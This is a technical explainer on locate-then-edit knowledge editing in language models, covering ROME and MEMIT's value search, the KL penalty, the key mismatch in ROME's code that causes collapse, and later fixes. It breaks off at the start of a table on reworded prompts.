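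| Model | Maximum length of δ relative to h | Largest change of direction (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 0.30 | 17° |
| GPT-J | 0.75 | 49° |
| LLaMA, in *Joint Knowledge Editing* | 0.90 | 64° |

The right limit appears to depend on the model. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* tunes it by sampling values between about 0.045 and 1.

After the search, MEMIT distributes δ over the edited layers, starting with the lowest. Each layer l receives the target shift

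r = (z − h_now) / (L − l + 1)

where L is the last edited layer and h_now is the hidden state after layer L, recomputed with the changes made so far. In GPT-J, layer 3 therefore aims for one sixth of the shift, layer 4 for one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 aims for all of the remainder. If every layer achieved its aim exactly, each would contribute one sixth. Meng and colleagues chose to spread the change because earlier work had found that editing is more robust when the weights change less.

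The layers do not meet their targets exactly, because MEMIT solves a least-squares problem that weighs the new facts against each layer's existing outputs. Suppose that each layer delivers 80% of its target, and ignore the effects that a change in one layer has on the next. Layer 3 would then contribute about 13% of δ and layer 8 about 21%, because earlier shortfalls are added to the later layers' targets. About 5% of δ would never be delivered. The edited model therefore only approximates the hidden state that the search found, whereas ROME imposes the value as an exact constraint.

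The change also means that the searches could run in parallel, because MEMIT computes the shift vector for each fact independently on the unedited model. ROME has to finish one edit before it starts the next. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, computing the vectors one by one took 6.54 hours, about 88% of the total time, and writing them into the weights took 0.90 hours.

MEMIT succeeded on 96.7% of 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-J, and ROME on 21.0%. This comparison is weak evidence about the value step, because ROME made its edits one after another, so each search ran on a model that the earlier edits had altered.

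### The objective in editors from 2025 and 2026

The value step has changed much less since 2022 than the formula for updating the weights. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) restates both terms of ROME's objective. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) looks for a vector to add to the original value and follows MEMIT in the details. AnyEdit++ and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also describe using gradient descent to find a value that makes the new object more likely.

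*DOW-KE* (2026) describes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as starting with the same search for the target value, which uses random prefixes and a KL penalty. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that after 4,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the success rate on the edited facts was 0 for ROME and MEMIT and 0.90 for AlphaEdit. If the three methods found their values in much the same way, the difference must come mainly from how they wrote those values into the weights, which is a good reason to pay attention to the update.

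A drawback of separating the two steps is that the search chooses v* without regard to what the update can achieve. *MetaKE* (2026) divides editing into a stage that optimizes the target and a stage that changes the weights under constraints. The second stage minimizes the distance from v* along with other quantities, so a value that produces "Paris" perfectly during the search may lose some of its effect once the editor has written it into the weights.

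Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, change the search itself. They note that most methods concentrate on the update, and they show why the shift vectors also affect how much two edits interfere. Each rank-one change is a column, the shift vector r, multiplied by a row u that depends on the key. The overlap between edits a and b, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, then factorizes:

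overlap = (r_a · r_b)(u_a · u_b)

If the two shift vectors are at right angles, the overlap is zero even when the keys are similar. Comparing the vectors of thousands of facts during the search would take too much memory, so Chen and colleagues reduce the overlap indirectly. They keep MEMIT's objective and add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the shift vector's entries. This pushes most entries towards zero, so two vectors are less likely to have large entries in the same positions. They tested the method by writing 2,000 facts at once into each of three models, and report substantial improvements over MEMIT.

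Their argument assumes that different facts need different numbers. Edits that move two landmarks to Paris may need many of the same numbers, and making each vector sparse would not separate them. The formula also describes interference between edits, so it does not explain why a single edit sometimes puts "Paris" in the wrong answer.

DOW-KE drops the intermediate target and optimizes the weights directly, end to end, so there is no separate vector that the update could fail to produce.

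## The KL penalty: what it protects and what it misses

The target term rewards any shift vector that makes "Paris" likely, even one that also changes everything else the model writes about the Space Needle. The objective's KL penalty is meant to prevent this.

### How KL divergence works

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. ROME uses

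KL(edited ‖ original) = Σ P_edited(w) ln(P_edited(w) / P_original(w))

where the sum covers every word w in the vocabulary, P_original is the unedited model's prediction, and P_edited is the prediction with the shift vector in place. The result is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the original model completes "The Space Needle is a" with "tower" (60%), "building" (39%) or "song" (1%). The table shows the divergence for three possible edited models, in both directions:

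| Change | tower | building | song | Edited relative to original | Original relative to edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 20 points to a likely word | 40% | 59% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Moves 20 points to an unlikely word | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Almost drops a likely word | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.44 | 1.13 |

In the second row, for example, ROME's direction gives 0.40 ln(0.40/0.60) + 0.39 ln(0.39/0.39) + 0.21 ln(0.21/0.01) = 0.48. This is about six times the divergence in the first row, although both edits lower the probability of "tower" by 20 percentage points. The formula weights each word by its probability in the edited model, so the penalty is largest when the edit gives high probability to words that were unlikely in the original model.

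ROME's direction of the KL divergence gives a smaller penalty when a word disappears than the opposite direction would. If the edited model never produced "building" and kept the other two words in proportion, the divergence would be 0.49 in ROME's direction and infinite in the opposite one. The public port of the code uses the same direction as Meng and colleagues. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) swaps the two distributions when it restates ROME's objective.

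### Essence drift

The penalty is meant to control essence drift, an unwanted change in what the model takes the subject to be. In their main example, Meng and colleagues used FT+L, the version of fine-tuning that limits the size of the weight changes, to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then described the island as a campus housing the University of Edinburgh's medical school. After the same edit with ROME, the model placed Loch Lomond near the island, which fits the new location without changing what the island is.

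Meng and colleagues note that essence drift is hard to detect with numbers and easier to notice by reading the generated text. Both edits would pass a benchmark that only checks whether "Scotland" is more probable than the original location.

ROME can also cause essence drift. When Meng and colleagues made Microsoft the creator of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one text from GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, though another still mentioned a game studio. GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit, which Meng and colleagues suggest may be because the larger model has more memory capacity. They show no ROME edits made without the penalty, so we can't tell from these examples how much drift it prevents.

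### Where the code reads the prediction

In the paper, the penalty uses a neutral prompt of the form "{subject} is a". The port compares a prediction other than the expected one, which would be for the word after "a", such as "tower" or "campus".

For each text, the port stores the position of the token where it adds the shift vector. In the neutral prompt, this is the last token of the subject, "le". The port also uses this position to select the prediction for the penalty, so the penalty applies to the model's prediction of the word after "Space Needle" rather than the word after "Space Needle is a".

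Since a GPT model reads from left to right, "is a" cannot affect this prediction. Replacing it with "was designed by", or deleting it, would leave the penalty unchanged. This conclusion comes from reading the port, and the paper does not mention it. If the original code selects the same position, the published results also rely on a penalty that covers only the word right after the name.

That word probably depends little on what the subject is, because a name is often followed by "is", "was" or a comma, whether it belongs to an island or a campus. The prediction may still contain some information about the category, but much less than a prediction after "is a" would.

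The position where the port reads the prediction also determines which effects of the shift vector the penalty can limit. Changing the stream at "le" affects the prediction there through the later layers, and it affects the tokens that follow through attention. The port's penalty depends only on the prediction at "le". When the prompt continues after the subject, the target term depends only on the effects through attention, because the model predicts "Paris" several tokens later. A shift vector could therefore greatly change what later tokens receive from "le" without any penalty, as long as the prediction at "le" stayed the same. If the port read the prediction at "a" instead, the penalty would also cover effects that pass through attention.

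The neutral prompt also has no prefix, so the penalty covers only one context, with the name at the start of the text, while the target term averages over many.

When the port copies the whole editing prompt into the subject field, the penalty can also work against the edit. The port then computes the penalty from the prediction at the end of that prompt, which the edit has to change, so the penalty directly opposes the target term.

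### How much the penalty counts

Meng and colleagues set the penalty's weight to λ = 100. Wang and colleagues used 0.0625, 1,600 times smaller, for ROME, MEMIT and PMET, though they describe their ROME settings as consistent with the original paper. They probably took this value from the default settings in the original repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*.

The two weights lead to very different searches. In the three-word example, moving 20 points from "tower" to "song" gives a divergence of 0.48, which adds 48 to the loss with the larger weight but only 0.03 with the smaller one. For comparison, the target term is 4.6 when the target's probability is 1%.

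The search ends early only if the total loss falls below 0.05. With a weight of 100, this requires a divergence below 0.0005. In the example, the edited model could then move only about 1.5 percentage points of probability from "tower" to "building", or 0.3 points from "tower" to "song". With a weight of 0.0625, the divergence could be as high as 0.8 if the other loss terms were close to zero. None of the changes in the table would exceed this limit.

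Such a strict limit doesn't necessarily prevent the edit if the penalty covers only the word after the name, because the shift vector can still produce "Paris" through attention. If the penalty covered the word after "is a", a weight of 100 would probably restrict the search much more.

Meng and colleagues report no experiments with a different weight or neutral prompt. Wang and colleagues varied the weight from 0.1 to 5 on 500 facts in GPT-J to compare the trade-off between edit success and specificity with that of their own method, which did better. They did not test weights of 0.0625 or 100, or vary the prompt, so their experiment does not show which weight works best or whether "is a" is a good choice.

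### Why one neutral prompt is not enough

Even if the code read the prediction after "a", the penalty would cover only one word. That word could be "popular" whether the model went on to say "island" or "campus". A model that still called the Space Needle a tower could also give the wrong architect, height or opening year. Liu and colleagues found this kind of error after ROME edits.

An editor could use more prompts, such as "The Space Needle was designed by" and "The Space Needle opened in the year". Each would protect one more prediction, but someone would have to decide which properties should stay the same. If the Space Needle moves to Paris, the country it stands in should change too. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when building their test set. After an edit that makes Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen, they accept that the model might also change his birthplace, but not his gender.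 They used GPT-4 to filter out test questions related to the edit.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the editor protects more than a neutral prompt. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial facts about 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders, each with eight relations such as "two places clockwise". They edited facts from one order, let the editor use relations from the second to limit unwanted changes, and kept the third for testing. ROME still badly distorted the model's internal arrangement of the entities, and the damage grew with the distance between an entity's old and new positions.

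This case is unusually difficult because the relations within a circle depend on one another, so changing one neighbor contradicts several other facts. Real facts about a building are less tightly connected. Still, the experiment shows that protecting chosen relations does not guarantee that the edit will preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

### Limiting changes in attention

Wang and colleagues restrict how an edit influences later tokens instead of protecting individual predictions. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head distributes weights that add up to 100% over that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. After ROME edits, some heads put far too much weight on the edited subject at the end of the prompt, which Wang and colleagues call attention drift.

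Edited models were tested on two kinds of questions. One is about another property of the subject, such as the color of the Eiffel Tower after an edit to its location. The other puts the edited fact before a question about something else, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". In both tests, the answer counts as correct if the model gives the true object a higher probability than the edit's target. GPT-J failed in more than half of the cases after a single ROME edit.

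To check whether attention was responsible, they ran the edited model with attention weights copied from the original model in ten consecutive layers. This reduced the probability of the edit's target by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other. Across edits, attention drift also correlated with the probability of the wrong answer (0.49 and 0.62). The length of the edited hidden state correlated with it less (0.01 and 0.31), which suggests that limiting the size of the shift vector would not be enough.

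Their correction, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a term to the value search:

L_SADR(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₗ Σₕ KL(Aₗₕ(xⱼ + p) ‖ Aₗₕᶻ(xⱼ + p))

Here Aₗₕ contains the attention weights of head h in layer l from the last token of the prompt in the original model, and Aₗₕᶻ contains the same head's weights when z replaces the edited layer's output. The search minimizes L(z) + γ L_SADR(z), where γ scales the new term. The formula for updating W does not change.

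The sum over h includes only heads whose weight on the subject's last token exceeds the highest weight that any head in that layer gave this token in the original model. If that highest weight was 30%, a head that rises from 5% to 25% adds nothing to the loss, but one that rises to 45% does. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on GPT-J, this selective version did better than restricting every head.

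They tested SADR with ROME, MEMIT and PMET on 1,683 facts. The table gives the results for ROME, in percent:

| Model | Method | Other properties of the subject | Edited fact before another question | Paraphrase score | Mean probability of the target on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 79.7 | 62.0 | 17.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 11.9 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 76.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME with SADR | 27.8 | 49.4 | 96.4 | 53.7 |
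| Llama 3, 8 billion | Unedited | 92.7 | 64.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | ROME | 29.4 | 52.2 | 99.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | ROME with SADR | 47.7 | 58.5 | 96.9 | 47.0 |

SADR recovers part of the lost specificity, but the models still get most questions about the subject's other properties wrong. SADR also makes the edit much weaker in many rewordings. On GPT-J, the average probability of the target on paraphrases falls by 23 points, but the paraphrase score falls by only about 3 because the target usually remains more probable than the original object.

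These SADR runs also allowed up to 80 search steps, while plain ROME allowed 20. The extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the improvement, because Wang and colleagues also ran plain ROME on GPT-J with up to 120 steps, and its trade-off between edit success and specificity was still worse than SADR's.

Another experiment suggests why the weaker edits may be hard to avoid. For 100 facts in GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues stopped the gradient from passing through the attention weights. The search could then optimize the information that heads transmit from the subject, but not how much attention they give it. About half of the facts no longer reached a target probability of 95%, and among these, the share of successful edits fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. ROME's search seems to depend on drawing more attention to the subject for many facts, so a term that limits this will make those edits harder.

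### Preserving the probabilities of the other words

A penalty on the editing prompt itself seems contradictory, because the edit is supposed to change the model's prediction there. KLOD, a method for fine-tuning from Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, avoids the conflict by leaving the target out of the comparison. Its loss is

L = L_odds + λ_nt L_nt + λ_prefix L_prefix

The first term raises the probability p of each target token until it reaches a threshold α:

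L_odds = average of max(0, ln(α/(1 − α)) − ln(p/(1 − p)))

With α = 0.85, this term becomes zero for a token once its probability reaches 85%, whereas the target in ROME's search is about 95%.

The second term compares the probabilities of all words other than the target, after rescaling them so that they add up to 100%:

L_nt = average of KL(q_original ‖ q_edited)

Suppose the original model completes the location prompt with "Seattle" (80%), "Tacoma" (15%) or "Paris" (5%). If the edit raises "Paris" to 85%, L_nt is zero when "Seattle" and "Tacoma" share the remaining 15% in their original ratio, at about 12.6% and 2.4%. An ordinary KL penalty at this position would also penalize the increase in "Paris". The third term, L_prefix, applies an ordinary KL penalty at the positions in the editing text where the model does not predict a target token. Both terms use KL(original ‖ edited), the reverse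 of ROME's direction, so they strongly penalize lowering the probability of words that were likely under the original model.

KLOD acts while fine-tuning changes the weights, and it has no separate search for a target value. Jeong and colleagues used λ_nt = 0.6 and λ_prefix = 1.2, and compared KLOD with ROME and with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that also changes one MLP matrix. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, the results were:

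| Model | Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | LocFT-BF | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | KLOD | 99.6 | 68.1 | 29.5 |

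The first two scores measure how often the model predicts the new answer's tokens, and the last measures how well it preserves its earlier predictions. LocFT-BF is the fairer comparison, since ROME was not designed for thousands of edits. KLOD preserved far more unrelated predictions than LocFT-BF in both models. On paraphrases, it scored about 8 points lower than LocFT-BF in Llama 3 but 13 points higher in Qwen.

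Jeong and colleagues also measured how much editing changed Llama 3's predictions on unrelated prompts. At the answer positions, the KL divergence between the original and edited models was 10.1 for LocFT-BF and 1.1 for KLOD. They attribute the improvement to the preserved distributions rather than to a weaker edit.

ROME's value search could include similar terms, because it already computes the model's predictions throughout the editing prompt. But ROME is a competing method in this comparison, so the results don't show how the terms would affect a search for a single shift vector. The test on unrelated prompts also doesn't show whether the terms would protect other facts about the Space Needle, such as its architect or opening year.

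## How the key and the value combine in the update

During the search, ROME adds the shift vector d in full to the edited layer's output in every context. The update then has to change W so that the layer adds this vector by itself. Written out in one line, the published formula contains the key k* four times:

W' = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

In the ROME paper, all four occurrences of the key in the update formula are the averaged key, k_avg. The released code uses k_avg only in the two places where C⁻¹ multiplies the key. In the other two, it uses k_bare, the key from the editing prompt without a prefix. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently discovered this mismatch while trying to explain why a single ROME edit sometimes ruins a model.

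### The delivered fraction

The code builds the update in three steps:

1. It computes u = C⁻¹k_avg, which becomes the row of the rank-one matrix.
2. It subtracts Wk_bare from v*. Since v* = v₀ + d, and v₀ is the layer's output for the prompt without a prefix, the result is exactly d.
3. It divides d by the number uᵀk_bare, which gives the column.

The new matrix is therefore W' = W + d uᵀ / (uᵀk_bare). Multiplying it by any key k gives

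W'k = Wk + a(k) d

a(k) = (k_avgᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k_avgᵀ C⁻¹ k_bare)

The delivered fraction a(k) is the multiple of the shift vector that the layer adds when it receives the key k. Despite its name, it can exceed 1 or be negative.

For the bare key, the numerator equals the denominator, so a(k_bare) = 1 and the layer adds exactly d. Any other key receives the full shift only if its numerator also equals the denominator. The average of a(k) over the prefixes is exactly 1 under the published formula, but in the code it is a(k_avg), which can differ from 1.

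In the code, the averaged key determines the direction in key space to which the edit responds, and the bare key determines how strongly it responds. This causes a problem when the bare key has almost no component along that direction, because the denominator is then close to zero and the code enlarges the whole update until the bare key receives d. The update's effect on every other key grows by the same factor.

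Whitening a key means multiplying it by C^(−1/2). The denominator equals the length of the whitened averaged key, times the length of the whitened bare key, times the cosine of the angle between them, which is called the whitened similarity of the two keys. The denominator can therefore be small because the whitened bare key is short or because the whitened similarity is low.

### A worked example

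Suppose each key has two numbers, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k_avg = (2, 2). Then C⁻¹k_avg = (0.5, 2).

If k_bare = (2, 1), the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. The averaged key's numerator is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 5, so this key receives 5/3 (about 1.67) times d. The edit is somewhat too strong after a typical prefix.

If k_bare = (2, −0.4), the denominator is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the averaged key receives 25 times d. If the second number were slightly lower, at −0.6, the denominator would be −0.2 and the averaged key would receive −25 times d, a huge shift in the wrong direction.

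Using the same key throughout avoids these extremes. The table compares the three versions, and includes an unrelated word whose key is (2, 0):

| Bare key | Keys in the update | Bare key receives | Averaged key receives | Unrelated key receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Averaged and bare (released code) | 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| (2, 1) | Averaged throughout | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 |
| (2, 1) | Bare throughout | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
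| (2, −0.4) | Averaged and bare (released code) | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| (2, −0.4) | Averaged throughout | 0.04 | 1 | 0.20 |
| (2, −0.4) | Bare throughout | 1 | 0.17 | 0.86 |

With the second bare key, the released code adds five times the shift vector even for the unrelated word, which is how an edit to one subject can damage the model's handling of all text. Using the averaged key throughout makes the denominator 5. This protects the rest of the model, but the bare key receives only 4% of the shift, so the edit fails when the prompt has no prefix. If the bare key is used throughout, the edit works without a prefix but is weak with one.

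When the averaged key replaces the bare key everywhere, the column becomes v* − Wk_avg instead of v* − Wk_bare. If v* still comes from the search on the prompt without a prefix, the layer adds multiples of d + W(k_bare − k_avg) rather than of d alone. These two vectors are close when the keys are similar, but can differ considerably in the cases that cause trouble.

### Collapse when the subject is the first token

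Yang and colleagues studied collapse in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each model, they took the facts in the CounterFact benchmark already known to make it collapse after one edit, and compared them with 1,000 random facts from the rest of CounterFact. Such cases are rare, and one comparison uses only 77 of the benchmark's 21,919 facts.

They split the update into its numerator, which is a matrix, and its denominator, and measured each separately. They then repeated the edits with the averaged key throughout, a version they call C-ROME, for "consistent". Perplexity on a small set of texts showed whether the model still worked:

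| Model | Average denominator, normal facts | Average denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity, unedited | Highest perplexity after a collapse case, released code | Highest perplexity after a collapse case, C-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| Llama 2 | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |

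The denominators, given here as absolute values, are over 200 times smaller in the collapse cases than in the normal cases. The numerators differ much less, being about twice as large as normal in GPT-2 XL and smaller than normal in Llama 2. If the averaged key's product with C⁻¹k_avg is around 10 in GPT-2 XL, as the normal facts suggest, a denominator of 0.04 would make the layer add about 250 times the shift vector after a typical prefix. The C-ROME results are strong evidence that mixing the two keys causes the collapse, because replacing one key with the other removed the collapse in all three models.

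In nearly all the collapse cases of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The bare key therefore comes from the first token of the text, while in the prefixed texts the same word comes later. The first tokens of normal prompts have the same unusual keys, and placing random text before the collapse prompts made their subjects' keys look normal. The unusual keys are therefore caused by the subject's position, not by the fact or the edit.

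Yang and colleagues mostly show these differences in two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances between high-dimensional vectors, but a direct measurement in GPT-2 XL supports the differences. At the edited layer, the keys of first tokens were on average 0.578 from their common center, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The two groups were similarly spread out until about layer 8, then the first tokens' keys rapidly converged. So the bare key of a first-token subject contains little information about which word the subject is.

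Using the bare key throughout may also be a problem for such subjects. If "China" and "Germany" have nearly the same key when they begin a text, an edit tied to one of those keys may affect the other subject, along with every other word that begins a text. Whitening could enlarge the small differences between keys, so we can't tell from the distances alone how far the edit would spread.

The reason first tokens differ is only partly clear. In a GPT model, the first token can attend only to itself. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to all the others, the first token's vectors resembled those of other tokens. Position also contributes in some models. When Yang and colleagues gave the first token the second token's position vector, GPT-2 XL's average perplexity in the collapse cases fell from 19,878 to 1,398, still about 20 times normal. In GPT-J, the same change left the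 average at around 27,000.

### Tests on new facts and newer models

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, present a tool for inspecting edits and use it to check this explanation on three new facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Subject and prompt | New object | Subject is one token | Subject comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of | Australia | No | Yes | No collapse |
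| The capital of Germany is | Paris | Yes | No | No collapse |
| China is located on the continent of | Antarctica | Yes | Yes | Perplexity rises about 50-fold |

The denominator and the size of the update were both around 10 for the first two edits. Both were off by three orders of magnitude for the third, and using the averaged key throughout brought them back to normal. Three hand-picked edits cannot show how often the problem occurs, but they separate the two conditions well. "Sri Lanka" begins its prompt but has more than one token, so its key comes from a later position. "Germany" is a single token, but "The capital of" precedes it.

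Many newer models avoid the problem by accident. The tokenizers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral place a special start token before every text, so the subject is never the first token. None of these three models collapsed when edited with the facts that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse, but all three collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the start token.

In CounterFact, 21 edits whose subjects end with a full stop cause collapse in Llama 2 but not in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral or Llama 3. Yang and colleagues do not explain these cases. The small denominator still accounts for the damage, but it does not explain why a full stop would make the bare key so different from the averaged one.

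### What consistent keys cost on first-token subjects

C-ROME protects the model, but the edit often doesn't work, as the example with a delivered fraction of 0.04 suggests. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested the edited models with a random prefix in front of the prompts for the collapse cases. They drew it from the prefixes used in the edit. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Facts and test prompts | Efficacy | Paraphrases |
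|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse cases, no added prefix | 5.19 | 14.29 |
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse cases, added prefix | 100 | 16.88 |
| GPT-2 XL | Other facts | 96.16 | 41.88 |
| GPT-J | Collapse cases, no added prefix | 30.59 | 30.77 |
| GPT-J | Collapse cases, added prefix | 100 | 32.94 |
| GPT-J | Other facts | 99.77 | 50.00 |
| Llama 2 | Collapse cases, no added prefix | 18.65 | 12.70 |
| Llama 2 | Collapse cases, added prefix | 91.27 | 29.37 |
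| Llama 2 | Other facts | 91.95 | 46.73 |

The first version of the paper gave Llama 2's efficacy with a prefix as only 12.70%, so both figures are in circulation.

The jump in efficacy fits the explanation well. The prefix moves the subject away from the start of the prompt, so the subject's key again resembles the averaged key and the layer adds roughly the intended change. But the test favors the remedy because the prefixes come from the edit itself. The remedy is also awkward in practice, since someone who types "China is located on the continent of" without a prefix will probably still get the old answer unless the software adds one.

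Adding a prefix raises paraphrase scores by only two or three points in the GPT models, because CounterFact's paraphrases already begin with unrelated text and their subjects are usually not first tokens. The mismatch between bare and averaged keys therefore cannot explain most of the gap between 16.88% and 41.88% in GPT-2 XL. These single-word subjects must have a further problem, perhaps in the value the search found for them.

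### Results on ordinary facts

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made 5,000 CounterFact edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, to find facts that break a model when edited. For each edit, they recorded the size of the update and the variety of words in the text the model then generated, because a collapsed model typically repeats one word. The edits fell into two clusters, one with unusually large updates. When they made edits one after another in the same model, the model collapsed at an unpredictable point in every series, on a fact from the large-update cluster. They found nothing in ROME's objective to explain the large updates, so they examined the code.

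They propose two repairs. The first, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, as C-ROME does. The second, p-ROME, uses the bare key throughout. The scores for single edits follow CounterFact's definitions:

| Model | Version | Efficacy score | Paraphrase score | Neighborhood score | Efficacy magnitude | Paraphrase magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Released code | 99.94 | 96.38 | 75.80 | 97.92 | 62.20 |
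| GPT-2 XL | r-ROME | 98.98 | 95.75 | 76.39 | 93.35 | 59.65 |
| GPT-2 XL | p-ROME | 99.68 | 88.67 | 76.28 | 97.68 | 46.60 |
| GPT-J | Released code | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 99.68 | 71.58 |
| GPT-J | r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 97.79 | 70.86 |
| GPT-J | p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 99.36 | 63.01 |

The delivered fraction, meaning the share of the full change d that the layer adds for a given key, accounts for much of this pattern. The efficacy prompt has no prefix, so the layer adds exactly d for that prompt under the released code and p-ROME. Under r-ROME, the layer adds all of d only for the averaged key, and the efficacy magnitude is lower in both models.

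With r-ROME, the paraphrase score rises by 2.8 points on GPT-J but falls slightly on GPT-2 XL, and the paraphrase magnitude falls in both models. These results only partly support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that r-ROME improves generalization. One possible reason for the lower magnitudes is that the released code usually adds somewhat more than the intended shift after a prefix, as in the first case of the worked example. Gupta and colleagues do not report the delivered fractions needed to confirm this.

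Comparing r-ROME with p-ROME helps explain why Meng and colleagues' overall score for GPT-2 XL fell by 3.1 points without prefixes. Gupta and colleagues measured a similar drop, from 89.18 for r-ROME to 87.15 for p-ROME. Almost all of the drop comes from the paraphrase score, and the neighborhood score barely changes. Averaging the key therefore mainly helps the edit work on reworded prompts. The benefit is smaller in GPT-J, where p-ROME still scores 97.04 on paraphrases.

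On GPT-2 XL, the released code does about as well as r-ROME and better than p-ROME. This makes sense because the code uses the averaged key for the update's direction, and using the bare key for its scale is reasonable as long as the two keys are similar. The error barely shows in benchmark averages because the facts that cause collapse make up well under 1% of CounterFact.

### Series of edits

A rare collapse matters much more when someone makes many edits to the same model. If 77 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts cause collapse, a random series of 5,000 would contain about 18 of them, and the first could be enough to ruin the model. Gupta and colleagues applied their 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another and then measured the scores:

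| Version | Efficacy score | Paraphrase score | Neighborhood score | Efficacy magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 11.23 |
| r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 72.14 |
| p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 95.31 |

Both repairs preserve most of the edits, which supports the view that the inconsistent keys caused the sudden breakdown. They protect other facts far less well. The unedited GPT-J has a neighborhood score of 83.0, and choosing between the two objects at random would give 50. After thousands of edits, r-ROME scores 59.52, so the model has lost most of its preference for the true answer in neighboring facts.

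Gupta and colleagues also tested the models on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Performance collapsed almost immediately with the released code. With r-ROME it lasted much longer, but the updates kept growing and performance eventually declined. The researchers regard this gradual damage as a limitation of ROME that consistent keys do not remove. Towards the end of the series of edits, p-ROME preserved these abilities better than r-ROME in GPT-J, but worse in GPT-2 XL.

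The maintainers of EasyEdit, a software library of editing methods, agreed to add r-ROME. The library also kept the original method, which Benz and colleagues used to reproduce the collapse. A study that reports results for "ROME" may therefore have used either version, and the difference matters for subjects that begin the prompt and for long series of edits.

### How much arrives and whether it fits

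The delivered fraction measures how much of the shift vector reaches a context, but another context may need a different vector. Verma and colleagues separate the two effects in their study of edits across languages. They use the same fraction with one consistent key in both the numerator and the denominator. If e is the shift that the other context would need, the remaining error is e − a(k)d. Its squared length, relative to that of d, is

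‖e − a(k)d‖² / ‖d‖² = (γ − a(k))² + ‖e_⊥‖² / ‖d‖²

where γd is the part of e that points along d, and e_⊥ is the part at right angles to it.

For example, let d = (4, 0) and e = (3, 2). Then γ = 0.75 and e_⊥ = (0, 2). A delivered fraction of 0.5 gives an error of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Raising the fraction to 0.75 removes the first term, but the second stays at 0.25, because the layer can only add multiples of d.

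After English edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the delivered fraction for German keys peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, and for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. The part at right angles was the larger obstacle across the languages and methods tested, so even a perfect match between keys would leave most of the error. Translation is an extreme change of wording, and an English paraphrase may need a shift much closer to d. But the same two terms apply to a paraphrase, and a better key can reduce only the shortfall in the delivered fraction.

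## Which rewordings and contexts the edit reaches

An edit can fail on a reworded prompt in two ways. The new wording may change the key, so the edited layer adds too little or too much of the shift vector. Or the key may stay the same and the layer may add the whole shift vector, but the later layers, now processing a different sentence, may not turn it into "Paris".

Which of these can happen depends on where the new words stand, because only text up to the end of the name can change the key. Suppose someone has edited the tower's location with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and then tries four others:

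| Prompt | What has changed | Key |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle stands in | Words after the name | Same |
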